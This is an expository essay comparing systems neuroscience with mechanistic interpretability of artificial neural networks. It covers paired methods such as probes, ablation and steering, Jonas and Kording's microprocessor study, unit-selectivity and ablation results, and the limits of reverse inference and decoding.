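# Explaining brains and artificial neural networks: problems that systems neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability share

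## What do the two fields study, and with which tools?

Systems neuroscience studies how networks of nerve cells produce perception, memory and action. Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field within machine learning, studies how trained artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and an early figure in the field, compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. In this analogy, the numbers inside a trained network correspond to the program's machine code, and the network's architecture corresponds to the machine that runs it.

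Although artificial neural networks are man-made, people write only the training procedure and do not choose the numerical weights it produces. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while what it learns is stored in millions of weights. (They conjecture that brains are similar, and that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be far easier to understand than the brain that results.) Someone who wants to know how the trained network tells a cat from a dog has to study it much as a biologist would, and the people who do this now use many of the biologist's methods.

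### Neurons, units and transformers

A neuron is a cell that receives chemical signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. Signals at excitatory synapses make the cell more likely to fire, and signals at inhibitory synapses make it less likely. If the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs along its output fibre and triggers chemical signals at the synapses there. A neuron's spikes are nearly identical, but their timing and frequency vary. Neuroscientists usually count the spikes and report a firing rate in spikes per second. This discards their exact timing, which matters in some systems, such as hearing.

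An artificial unit is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function *f*:

activation = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

One common choice of *f* leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A positive weight is roughly like an excitatory synapse, a negative weight is like an inhibitory one, and the activation is like a firing rate, although the units don't produce spikes. A layer is a set of units that work in parallel, typically on the output of the previous layer. Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the network's errors. AlexNet, an image classifier that *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) uses as an example, has eight layers and 60 million parameters. *Multilevel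 Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) mentions networks with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Large language models use an architecture called the transformer, of which Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give a plain account. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of blocks. Each block contains several attention heads and a feed-forward layer, which compute something from the current vectors and add the result back in. Researchers call the running total for each token the residual stream:

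vector after a block = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer

An attention head moves information between tokens. It scores the current token against itself and each earlier token, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to add a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current token's vector. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with components for both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal components if "baseball" occurs earlier in the passage. The feed-forward layer consists of ordinary units like the one described above and works on each token separately. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because the heads and layers all add to the same stream, a researcher can split it at any point into their separate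 contributions, but researchers have found no equally convenient structure in a brain.

### The paired methods

Most of the main methods in one field have a counterpart in the other:

| What the researcher is after | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | **Electrode recording**: thin probes pick up the spikes of nearby neurons. | **Logged activations**: software saves the output of every unit as the network runs. |
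| What a unit responds to | **Tuning curve**: a plot of a neuron's average response against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar. | **Top-activating examples**: the inputs, out of a large collection, that drive a unit's activation highest. |
| What information is there | **Decoder**: a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a variable from recorded activity. | **Probe**: the same kind of classifier, with activations as its input. |
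| What fails without a part | **Lesion**: damage to brain tissue, through injury, disease or an experimenter's intervention. | **Ablation**: removing a unit or component, or replacing its activity with an uninformative value. |
| What follows from imposed activity | **Optogenetics**: genetic modification makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, so that an experimenter can switch them on or off. | **Activation patching**: copying activity from one run of a model into another. **Steering**: adding a chosen direction to a model's activations. |
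| The wiring | **Connectome**: a map of every neuron and connection in a nervous system or part of one. | **Weights**: the strengths of all the connections, stored in a file. |

Some of these pairs are closer than others. For example, a decoder and a probe are the same tool with different names. Neuroscientists also use encoding models, which work in the opposite direction by predicting a unit's activity from properties of the input. According to He and colleagues, these models are comparatively rare in interpretability. They consider this unfortunate because an encoding model shows how much of the activity the known features leave unexplained.

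Tuning curves and top-activating examples correspond less closely. A tuning curve includes weak and moderate responses, while a list of top-activating examples shows only the strongest, which may leave out much of what a unit does. The two methods have nonetheless led to similar discoveries. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, and interpretability researchers found edge detectors in the early layers of image classifiers. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) compares the "concept cells" of the human medial temporal lobe, including neurons selective for the actress Jennifer Aniston, with a Golden Gate Bridge feature in a language model. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a pattern across many units. In both kinds of network, few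 units respond to only one nameable thing. Neuroscientists call the more common mixture of responses mixed selectivity. Interpretability researchers call units with such responses polysemantic and explain them by superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units.

Ablating part of an artificial network is similar to lesioning a brain, but researchers must also choose what to put in place of the original activity. The options He et al. list are zero, the average over many inputs, the original value with random noise added, and the value from a different input. This choice can change the result. Neuroscientists choose between permanent damage and temporary silencing, and they can seldom remove exactly one neuron.

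Optogenetics and patching are the least similar pair of tools. Optogenetics uses light to turn chosen neurons on or off. Patching gives a component the exact activity it had on another input, which is often technically infeasible in a brain. Steering is closer to optogenetics. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) describes how Anthropic briefly released a version of its model Claude in 2024 with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned far up, and how the conversation came back to the bridge whatever anyone asked.

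Mapping the wiring of a brain takes far more work than finding the wiring of an artificial network, which an interpretability researcher can read from a file. Nautilus magazine describes the laboratory of Jeff Lichtman, where a 61-beam electron microscope photographs finely sliced brain tissue. The parts of each neuron must then be annotated in three dimensions to produce a wiring diagram.

### What access buys, and what it does not

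Olah's short note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains why he finds his own work much easier than neuroscience, a field he admits to knowing little about. A neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from some neurons for a limited number of stimuli. Olah can record every unit's response to millions of images, and he can return to the same, unchanged units if he forgot to check something. In his account, a connectome shows which neurons connect but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly, while the weights of an artificial network give both. He can also edit the network. One team removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating units in the image generator, and another blinded a game-playing agent to one particular enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

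Olah also values being able to study the same network as everyone else. He and his colleagues all know that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image classifier, is a car detector. A neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron in someone else's paper can never record from it, and even the person who discovered it will soon lose access to it. Barrett and colleagues add that the network's whole history is on record, including every stimulus it has received and the learning process that set its weights.

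Parts of this list are out of date. Olah was thinking mainly of image classifiers that repeat the same unit at every position in the picture. Early vision in InceptionV1 therefore has only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. Researchers can study 1,000 units one at a time, but a large language model has far too many for that. Researchers also can't all study the same model unless its developer publishes the weights, and the companies with the most capable models mostly do not.

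Even researchers who can intervene on any unit can't test every combination. A network of *n* units has 2ⁿ subsets that could be silenced, or about 10³⁰¹ for a thousand units. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, cites results according to which the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with its size in the worst case. Real networks may require fewer, but researchers still have to start with some idea of what to look for.

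Neuroscientists are often better placed to work out which computation to look for. Natural selection has partly shaped how animals behave, which narrows the search. For example, an animal feeding in a patch of dwindling food does best to leave when its rate of return drops below average. Many species do this, He and colleagues report, so a researcher who studies foraging knows what computation the brain has to carry out. Brains also have distinct areas and cell types and must run on little energy, which narrows the search further. By contrast, the attention heads in a transformer layer typically have the same design and differ at first only in their random weights.

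Neuroscientists can also draw on decades of work on behaviour alone. By 1936 experiments had shown that listeners locate a sound partly from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. This allowed Lloyd Jeffress to propose a specific mechanism in 1948 that physiologists could test, with slow-conducting nerves and an array of cells whose positions represent the time difference. Interpretability researchers have looked for the mechanisms of planning and deception in language models, but He and colleagues doubt that anyone had characterised those behaviours well enough to know what the mechanisms should explain. The builders of a network do know its objective, which neuroscientists can only guess at for the brain. But knowing that a model was trained to predict the next token explains little about how it does arithmetic, just as knowing that evolution favours leaving offspring explains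 little about how memory works.

The two fields also differ in how long their subjects stay in use. Neuroscientists have studied the same few species for generations, and what they learn about mice this year will still apply to mice in ten years. A saved model does not change, but its developers replace it within months, and a result about one model may not hold for the next.

### Who drew the comparison

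In their 2019 review, Barrett, Morcos and Macke described the relationship between the fields mostly as an exchange of techniques. Both fields could use receptive-field analysis (finding the stimulus that a neuron prefers), ablation, and methods for finding simple structure in the activity of large populations. They also concluded that better instruments for studying the brain would be necessary but not sufficient to understand it, because researchers had complete access to artificial networks, whose parts are much simpler than neurons, and still did not fully understand the solutions those networks learn. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), as its title indicates, uses artificial networks to test neuroscience's methods.

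In 2024, two groups used ideas from neuroscience to advise interpretability researchers. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that the two fields share goals, concepts and methods, and differ in principle only in their material, since brains are opaque and artificial networks are accessible. They object that many interpretability studies find a component with a causal effect on behaviour but don't say what operation it performs. To address this, both they and He and colleagues propose using the three levels of analysis of the neuroscientist David Marr. For example, a cash register adds (the computational level), follows some procedure on some kind of numeral (the algorithmic level), and has gears or chips that carry out the procedure (the implementation level). They judge that most interpretability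 work is at the implementation level.

Methods have also moved from interpretability to neuroscience. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an essay for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Ba (2025) describes applying sparse autoencoders to recordings from real neurons. These networks rewrite activity as a sum of a few learned components. His team used them to separate the responses of dopamine neurons into one component for the value of a stimulus and another for its salience. Ba leaves open whether such components are the true ones.

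The Transmitter's essayist is more pessimistic about the exchange, arguing that neuroscientists have taken up prediction from machine learning and machine-learning researchers have taken up causal explanation from neuroscience, but that the borrowed tools were already unreliable, having failed years ago on a circuit as simple as a microprocessor. Olah was more hopeful in his March 2026 keynote at Cosyne, the annual conference of computational and systems neuroscience. He argued that models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers cannot understand the models, they probably cannot understand the brain either. The attendee who reported the talk agreed but thought Olah had misjudged his audience, many of whom care more about animals than about intelligence in general. The audience applauded an openly hostile question.

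Much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists is about inference, and it would remain even if every recording were perfect. Suppose a probe can tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. The model may rely on that information, or it may never use it. Or suppose that ablating an attention head ruins the model's grammar. The head may do grammatical work itself, or it may only supply something that the grammatical work needs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that interpretability still has no general account of how to get from results like these to claims about mechanism, and that neuroscientists have repeatedly met the same problem. The question for each method in the two fields is therefore what its observations justify concluding.

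## What happens when neuroscience's methods are tried on a chip we fully understand?

Researchers can test what a method can establish by trying it on a system they already understand. Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who studied how cells kill themselves, did this as a thought experiment in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). His field was publishing about 10,000 papers a year, and he worried that researchers understood less as they learned more facts. So he imagined biologists trying to repair an old Russian radio with about a hundred parts.

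In Lazebnik's telling, the biologists buy many working radios of the same model, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without a long extendable metal object. Another finds radios that depend on a piece of graphite instead. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which part the radio uses. (The two parts are probably aerials, and the switch a waveband selector.) The biologists could now replace a part that had visibly burned out, but they couldn't fix a radio with several parts out of tune, because neither the look of the parts nor their connections would reveal the fault. Lazebnik blames the biologists' language. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives quantities, so any engineer can calculate with it, whereas biologists draw a favourite protein surrounded by arrows.

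In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) retells the story with brain scientists and a desktop computer. His researchers compare 25 normal machines with 25 that have broken disk controllers. They learn to diagnose the fault from the machines' activity but still have no idea how a computer works.

### The chip and the standard

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of the Atari game console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) connect. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment. Jonas and Kording used it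 to start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated these as three behaviours of an animal. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick.

Jonas and Kording could compare every result with what electrical engineers know about the processor. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts it needs. To add two numbers, for example, it passes the contents of two registers (small stores of one byte each) to its arithmetic unit and saves the sum. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording count an analysis as producing understanding if it leads towards this hierarchy. They deliberately chose a demanding standard, and regard knowing which part of the chip serves which function as a very early step.

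### What each analysis returned

The lesions gave the most misleading result. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped just one. The chip has no transistors dedicated to a particular game such as Donkey Kong, though a similar result in a brain could easily be taken as evidence of cells dedicated to one behavior. The chip's transistors serve simple operations like addition, which any program can use, and presumably one game's start-up code needed an operation that the others' did not. A transistor stuck on also sends wrong signals to the rest of the circuit, so some failures may reflect interference rather than the loss of a needed part.

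For the tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted a transistor's recent spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper shows five, none of which is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the curves reflect different stages of the game, which would change both the picture and the transistor's activity.

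Two other analyses produced data that look much like a brain's. Most pairs among 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found this combination in real neurons and often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact. Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching over small regions of the chip to imitate the local field potential, the combined electrical signal of many nearby cells. Each region had its own rhythms, and the signal weakened at higher frequencies roughly as it does in brains. On the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation. If a deterministic machine with one kind of component can produce such statistics, finding them in a brain is weak evidence for any particular theory of how the brain works.

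The remaining three analyses each found something true. The first applied an algorithm for discovering cell types to the wiring diagram of a region with three registers. One of the "types" it found contained transistors that store information, two others consisted mostly of inverters (which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa), and another controlled the registers' access to a shared data line. Jonas and Kording are unimpressed because the chip has only one physical type of transistor. This seems a bit harsh, since the groups do have different functions. But the algorithm returned only unlabelled groups, and people who already knew the circuit had to identify what each one was for.

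The second used dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many units with a few shared patterns. In the version they used, non-negative matrix factorisation, one looks for two tables of non-negative numbers whose product approximates the recorded activity:

activity (transistors × time) ≈ *W* (transistors × patterns) · *H* (patterns × time)

Jonas and Kording settled on six patterns because that number was the easiest to interpret. One pattern followed the processor's clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and nobody has such a list for the brain. Finding the clock also doesn't show what the processor computes on each tick.

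The third was Granger causality, which neuroscientists use to estimate which regions influence which. A signal *X* "Granger-causes" a signal *Y* if knowing the past of *X* improves predictions of *Y* beyond what the past of *Y* already allows. In the simplest version one fits two models:

*Y*ₜ = a₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + … + aₚ*Y*ₜ₋ₚ + error

*Y*ₜ = c₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + … + cₚ*Y*ₜ₋ₚ + b₁*X*ₜ₋₁ + … + bₚ*X*ₜ₋ₚ + error

If the second model has reliably smaller errors, the analyst draws an arrow from *X* to *Y*. The conditional version used here also includes the past of the other recorded signals in both models, to rule out some indirect influences. This method correctly detected, from the regional averages, that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. It also wrongly detected communication between two parts of the decoder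 that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. An analyst without the engineers' knowledge could not have told which arrows were correct.

### Objections

The obvious objection is that brains, unlike chips, are noisy, massively parallel, able to reorganise after damage and shaped by evolution without a blueprint. Jonas and Kording agree that one should be careful about generalising, but they think most of the differences make the chip the easier case, since it is smaller, has one kind of component and permits any experiment. This reply works well for most of the analyses but less well for lesions. Tyler Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that a damaged chip tends either to crash or to run, while damage to neurons more often changes behaviour subtly. He thinks that mapping functions may therefore teach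 us more about brains than about chips. He gives the example of larval zebrafish swimming against a simulated current. When researchers destroyed small groups of neurons that were active during swimming, some fish swam less vigorously, and others swam more often. Checking only whether the first frame appears would miss such differences.

A second complaint is that the games Donkey Kong and Pitfall each involve many operations at once, whereas neuroscientists try to compare tasks that differ in one respect, such as reaching and grasping. Jonas and Kording largely concede this. They write that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, but that it is extremely hard to find a behaviour that engages only one aspect of a brain. When someone raised the point in *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a public question session on Reddit, Jonas replied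 that the chip's limited repertoire made it more like a tiny worm than a mouse or a human.

Others say that no competent neuroscientist would use the methods so naively. Jonas reported in the same session that one critic had called the paper proof that he was a bad experimentalist, and that many colleagues accepted the criticism of every method except their own. Kording answered that the statisticians who develop measures of functional connectivity know that these don't show causes, but that every experimentalist he had discussed them with wanted to interpret them causally. If his experience is typical, the naive use is common enough to be worth testing.

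Benster's objection is more constructive. He points out that Jonas and Kording left out a powerful kind of experiment, stimulating small groups of transistors and recording the outputs. Someone who did this would soon identify the logic gates, could then identify an adder in the same way, and might work up to the full hierarchy with the help of the wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording themselves suggest that someone who already understood binary numbers could find an adder by controlling the inputs and outputs of a small region. To apply this method to the brain, neuroscientists would need to know where a module begins and ends, and Benster is unsure whether the brain has modules of this sort at all. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* argues that natural selection has given brains modular hierarchies too, though of a different kind from a computer's.

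The most detailed published response, Fakhar and Hilgetag's *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), examines the method of removing one part at a time. It uses an evolved network of 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders badly but better than chance (337 points on average, against 148 for random play). Removing neuron 0 did little harm, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Neuron 0 represents "do nothing" and normally inhibits itself through this connection. Without that inhibition, it takes over and the player freezes. Removing the whole neuron also removes the "do nothing" signal, so the player doesn't freeze.

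To catch such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned many combinations of neurons and gave each neuron its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. To calculate it, one adds the neurons back in a random order, records how much the score changes when a given neuron is added, and averages that change over many orders. By this measure, neuron 0 is the most important in the network. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that the value does not show what a neuron computes. It also measures something different from the effect of a single lesion, because it averages over heavily damaged networks that would never occur in normal play. Combined lesions thus correct an error in the chip study's method but do not bring us much closer to the kind of understanding Jonas and Kording wanted.

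### Scoring methods against a known answer

Jonas and Kording proposed that neuroscientists test their methods on processors, reasoning that a method that fails on a simple processor is unlikely to succeed on a brain. Wang and Kording (2022) applied this idea in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*. They disturbed each distinct transistor and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. They then measured how well various methods could recover these influences using only recordings of the undisturbed processor.

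How well a method appears to work depends heavily on how it is scored. Granger causality reached 0.81 on a common measure, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real influence above a randomly chosen spurious one. But real influences are rare (about 300 among 36,000 pairs in one stretch of recording), so a method with this score can still produce mostly false positives. On the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes this rarity into account, Granger causality scored 0.13 out of 1 on Donkey Kong, the same as plain correlation. A neural network that Wang and Kording had trained on known influences elsewhere in the chip scored 0.48.

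Their data also complicate the idea of a fixed list of causes. Disturbing transistor 452 affected many others at one moment, but few or almost none at two earlier moments. Disturbing a different transistor affected no others, despite its wiring.

Interpretability researchers can go a step further and build the answer into the network. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a short human-written program, for example one that sorts a list, directly into the weights of a transformer. Since the programmer knows which components carry out which step, one can check whether a method for finding circuits picks out the right components and connections. Compiled weights look very unlike those that training produces, however. InterpBench, a later collection of test networks, therefore uses training to place a known algorithm in chosen components, and penalises the network whenever other components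 influence the output. (Planted algorithms mainly show what a method misses. To find out how readily it invents mechanisms, researchers can run it on networks with random weights.)

A method that does well on such networks may still do badly on an ordinary language model. A trained model may hold its features in superposition, whereas a compiled program keeps its variables separate. The test's designers also choose an algorithm that people can write down in a few steps, but a trained model may have no such algorithm, or may use several at once. Training the test networks more realistically helps with the first problem but not the second.

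Wang and Kording's results give some idea of how far a method's success carries over to new data. Their trained method did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders (0.44 and 0.49) as on Donkey Kong, although it was not trained on those two games, but all three ran on the same chip. A version they trained on simulated brain scans usually did very well on new simulations, but noticeably worse on three whose activity differed strongly from anything in its training.

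## If activity tracks a variable, does the network use it?

Some transistors in the game chip switched at a rate that tracked the screen's brightness, although they played no direct part in setting the brightness. This can happen in any network, because a unit's activity depends on its incoming connections, while its influence on behaviour depends on its outgoing ones. Recording activity alone therefore doesn't show what influence a unit has. The same problem applies to anything a classifier extracts from thousands of units at once.

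### Tuning curves and concept cells

In symbols, a unit's tuning curve is

*f*(*s*) = E[*r* | *s*]

Here *s* is a property of the stimulus, *r* is the response on a single presentation, and E[*r* | *s*] is the average of *r* over presentations with that value of *s*. For categories, researchers often reduce the curve to one number, a selectivity index. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted theirs from neuroscience:

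selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that drives it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation across all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that responds to one class only. A unit that averages 0.9 for beds and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit with a little information about every class scores low, so the index can overlook informative units.

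Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 description of angle-selective cells in cats did much to establish the habit of describing a cell by what it responds to. Horace Barlow built on such findings in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), proposing what he called a neuron doctrine. In this theory, a perception corresponds to activity in a fairly small number of highly selective cells, each representing something about as complex as what a word names. If he was right, a good tuning curve comes close to explaining a cell, because what the cell responds to most strongly is also what it signals to the rest of the brain.

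In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported the best-known evidence for cells like these, using electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients. One neuron responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. In 2021 OpenAI described similar units in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. A "Spider-Man" unit responded to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco unit. They suspected that the model stores this information as a pattern across many units.

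OpenAI also reported some evidence that these units affect CLIP's output. A "finance" unit responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so the researchers added "$$$" to an image of a dog, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. But adding text to an image changes the activity of many units, so this result doesn't isolate the contribution of one.

### Do selective units matter more?

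If a network relies mainly on selective units, removing one should do more damage than removing an unselective one. Morcos and colleagues tested this in three image classifiers by setting units to zero, one at a time. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from its removal was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying a unit through the inputs that activate it most may be misleading.

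Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging over classes had hidden the damage. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. With 365 classes, even a loss of 50 percentage points on one of them lowers the average by only 0.14 points. When they instead measured the damage from removing each unit by its worst-hit class, selectivity predicted the damage well. Picking the worst of 365 classes will overstate the damage a little, since some of the variation is chance, but chance would not explain why removing a unit that responds to beds lowers accuracy on bedrooms.

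Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to groups of units. They labelled each unit with the visual concept that best matched the image regions where it was most active. In a 512-unit layer of another place classifier, the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The classifier told ski resorts from all other places with 81.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Removing those four units lowered this to 64.0%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell by less than one percentage point. Removing the other 492 units instead left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%.

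The two groups measured different properties, so this result need not contradict that of Morcos and colleagues. A unit that detects snow is easy to interpret, but it may respond to ski slopes, glaciers and igloos as well as ski resorts, and so have low selectivity for any one class. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched concepts were the ones that mattered to many classes. They also chose their twenty units by how much removing each one hurt performance, not by how interpretable it was, so the ski-resort result mainly shows that a few units carry most of the information for a class.

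In an image generator, removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees in its pictures of churches by 53.3%. Switching on 20 units that matched doors added doors to buildings, but almost never to the sky.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, took a different approach because removing single units has a blind spot. If several units do the same job, removing any one of them has little effect, even when the job is essential. Removal also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place. So they trained new networks with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

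loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity of the units)

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a moderate penalty cut mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Rewarding selectivity always lowered accuracy, and a strong reward brought it down to about 25%. A search for the most selective combinations of units tested whether the penalty had merely moved selectivity out of single units and into combinations. These combinations were also less selective than in ordinary networks.

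These results show that a network can classify images with much less selectivity than it normally develops. But a network trained in the ordinary way may still use its selective units. The importance of selectivity may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it is important for learning during the first passes through the training data.

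*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet, where face-selective units form clusters. Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of these units in the model's vision component impaired its recognition of faces, and driving 15% of them made it report a face for nearly every stimulus. Suppressing many similar units together leaves fewer to compensate, which may be why selectivity predicts importance better here than in experiments on single units. Overall, a selective unit is a reasonable place to look for something the network uses, but its degree of selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

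### From active regions to decoded patterns

The same kind of inference is common in brain imaging. A functional MRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Suppose a region becomes active during a moral dilemma, and earlier studies found the same region active when people were afraid. It is tempting to conclude that moral dilemmas involve fear. Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, analysed this step from activity to mental process, known as reverse inference, with Bayes' rule:

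P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Experiments on fear estimate how often the region is active when fear is present, P(activity | process). Inferring fear from activity requires P(process | activity), which also depends on how common fear is and how often the region is active without it. Suppose the region is active in 80% of tasks that involve fear and 40% of tasks that don't. If half of all tasks involve fear, activity raises the probability of fear from 50% to 67%. If one task in ten does, activity raises it from 10% to 18%. Reverse inference can provide some evidence, but the evidence is weak when the region responds to many things, as most regions do. The same arithmetic applies to a language model feature that researchers have labelled "deception".

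Averaging over a region also throws away the pattern of activity within it. A decoder keeps the pattern. The simplest kind, a linear decoder or linear probe, takes a list of activities **h** (firing rates, voxels or activations) and estimates the probability that some variable *z* is present:

P(*z* = 1 | **h**) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

The product **w** · **h** is a weighted sum of the activities, and σ maps the total into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher fits the weights **w** and the constant *b* on part of the data and tests them on the rest. Accuracy above chance on the unseen part means the activity contains information about *z*. Decoders can reveal much that averages miss. For example, *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes a team that excluded the region known as the "face area" and could still tell from patterns in the visual cortex whether people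 were viewing faces.

Ritchie and colleagues object to a further inference, which they call the decoder's dictum. It holds that if information can be decoded from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. The usual defence is that a linear decoder adds up weighted inputs, as a neuron does, so a downstream neuron could read whatever the decoder can. A more powerful classifier might extract information that no neuron could. Ritchie and colleagues answer that even a linear decoder uses anything that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain does the same.

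Their best evidence comes from vision, where recordings of single cells have already shown much of what each area encodes. Most cells in area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet one imaging study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Decoders can also miss information that is present. One team could not decode the identity of faces from scans of certain regions in monkeys' brains, although recordings from single neurons there showed that identity was strongly represented. Some of these failures occur because scanners have coarse resolution, a problem that logged activations from artificial networks don't have. But even a perfect recording would show only what another part of the network could read.

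A partial test of whether the brain uses decoded information is whether that information predicts behaviour. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, used scans of 15 people looking at 92 pictures of objects. At each place in the visual brain, they trained a linear decoder to separate animate things from inanimate ones and measured how far each picture's activity lay from the decoder's boundary. If the brain uses a similar boundary, pictures far from it should be easy to classify, and people should respond to them faster. The response times came from 50 other people, who sorted the same pictures online.

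The decoder worked at 11,745 voxels, but distance from the boundary predicted response times for animate things at only 6,410 of them. It didn't predict response times for inanimate things at any voxel. The decoder could tell faces from bodies at 10,661 voxels, but distance from the boundary predicted face recognition times at only 226. These results suggest that much decodable information plays no part in the decision. But the correlation with response times is probably harder to detect than the information itself, so some voxels may have missed the threshold for lack of data.

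Even in the remaining voxels, the correlation does not imply a causal link, as Grootswagers and colleagues note. Animate things also tend to differ from inanimate ones in shape, which earlier experiments of this kind had not controlled for. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, chose pictures in which animacy and shape varied independently, and still found a correlation between neural distance and response time. That rules out shape as the explanation, but the region might still only reflect a decision that the brain makes elsewhere. Interventions can reveal such cases. For example, monkeys still make good decisions after researchers silence a parietal area whose activity tracks those decisions.

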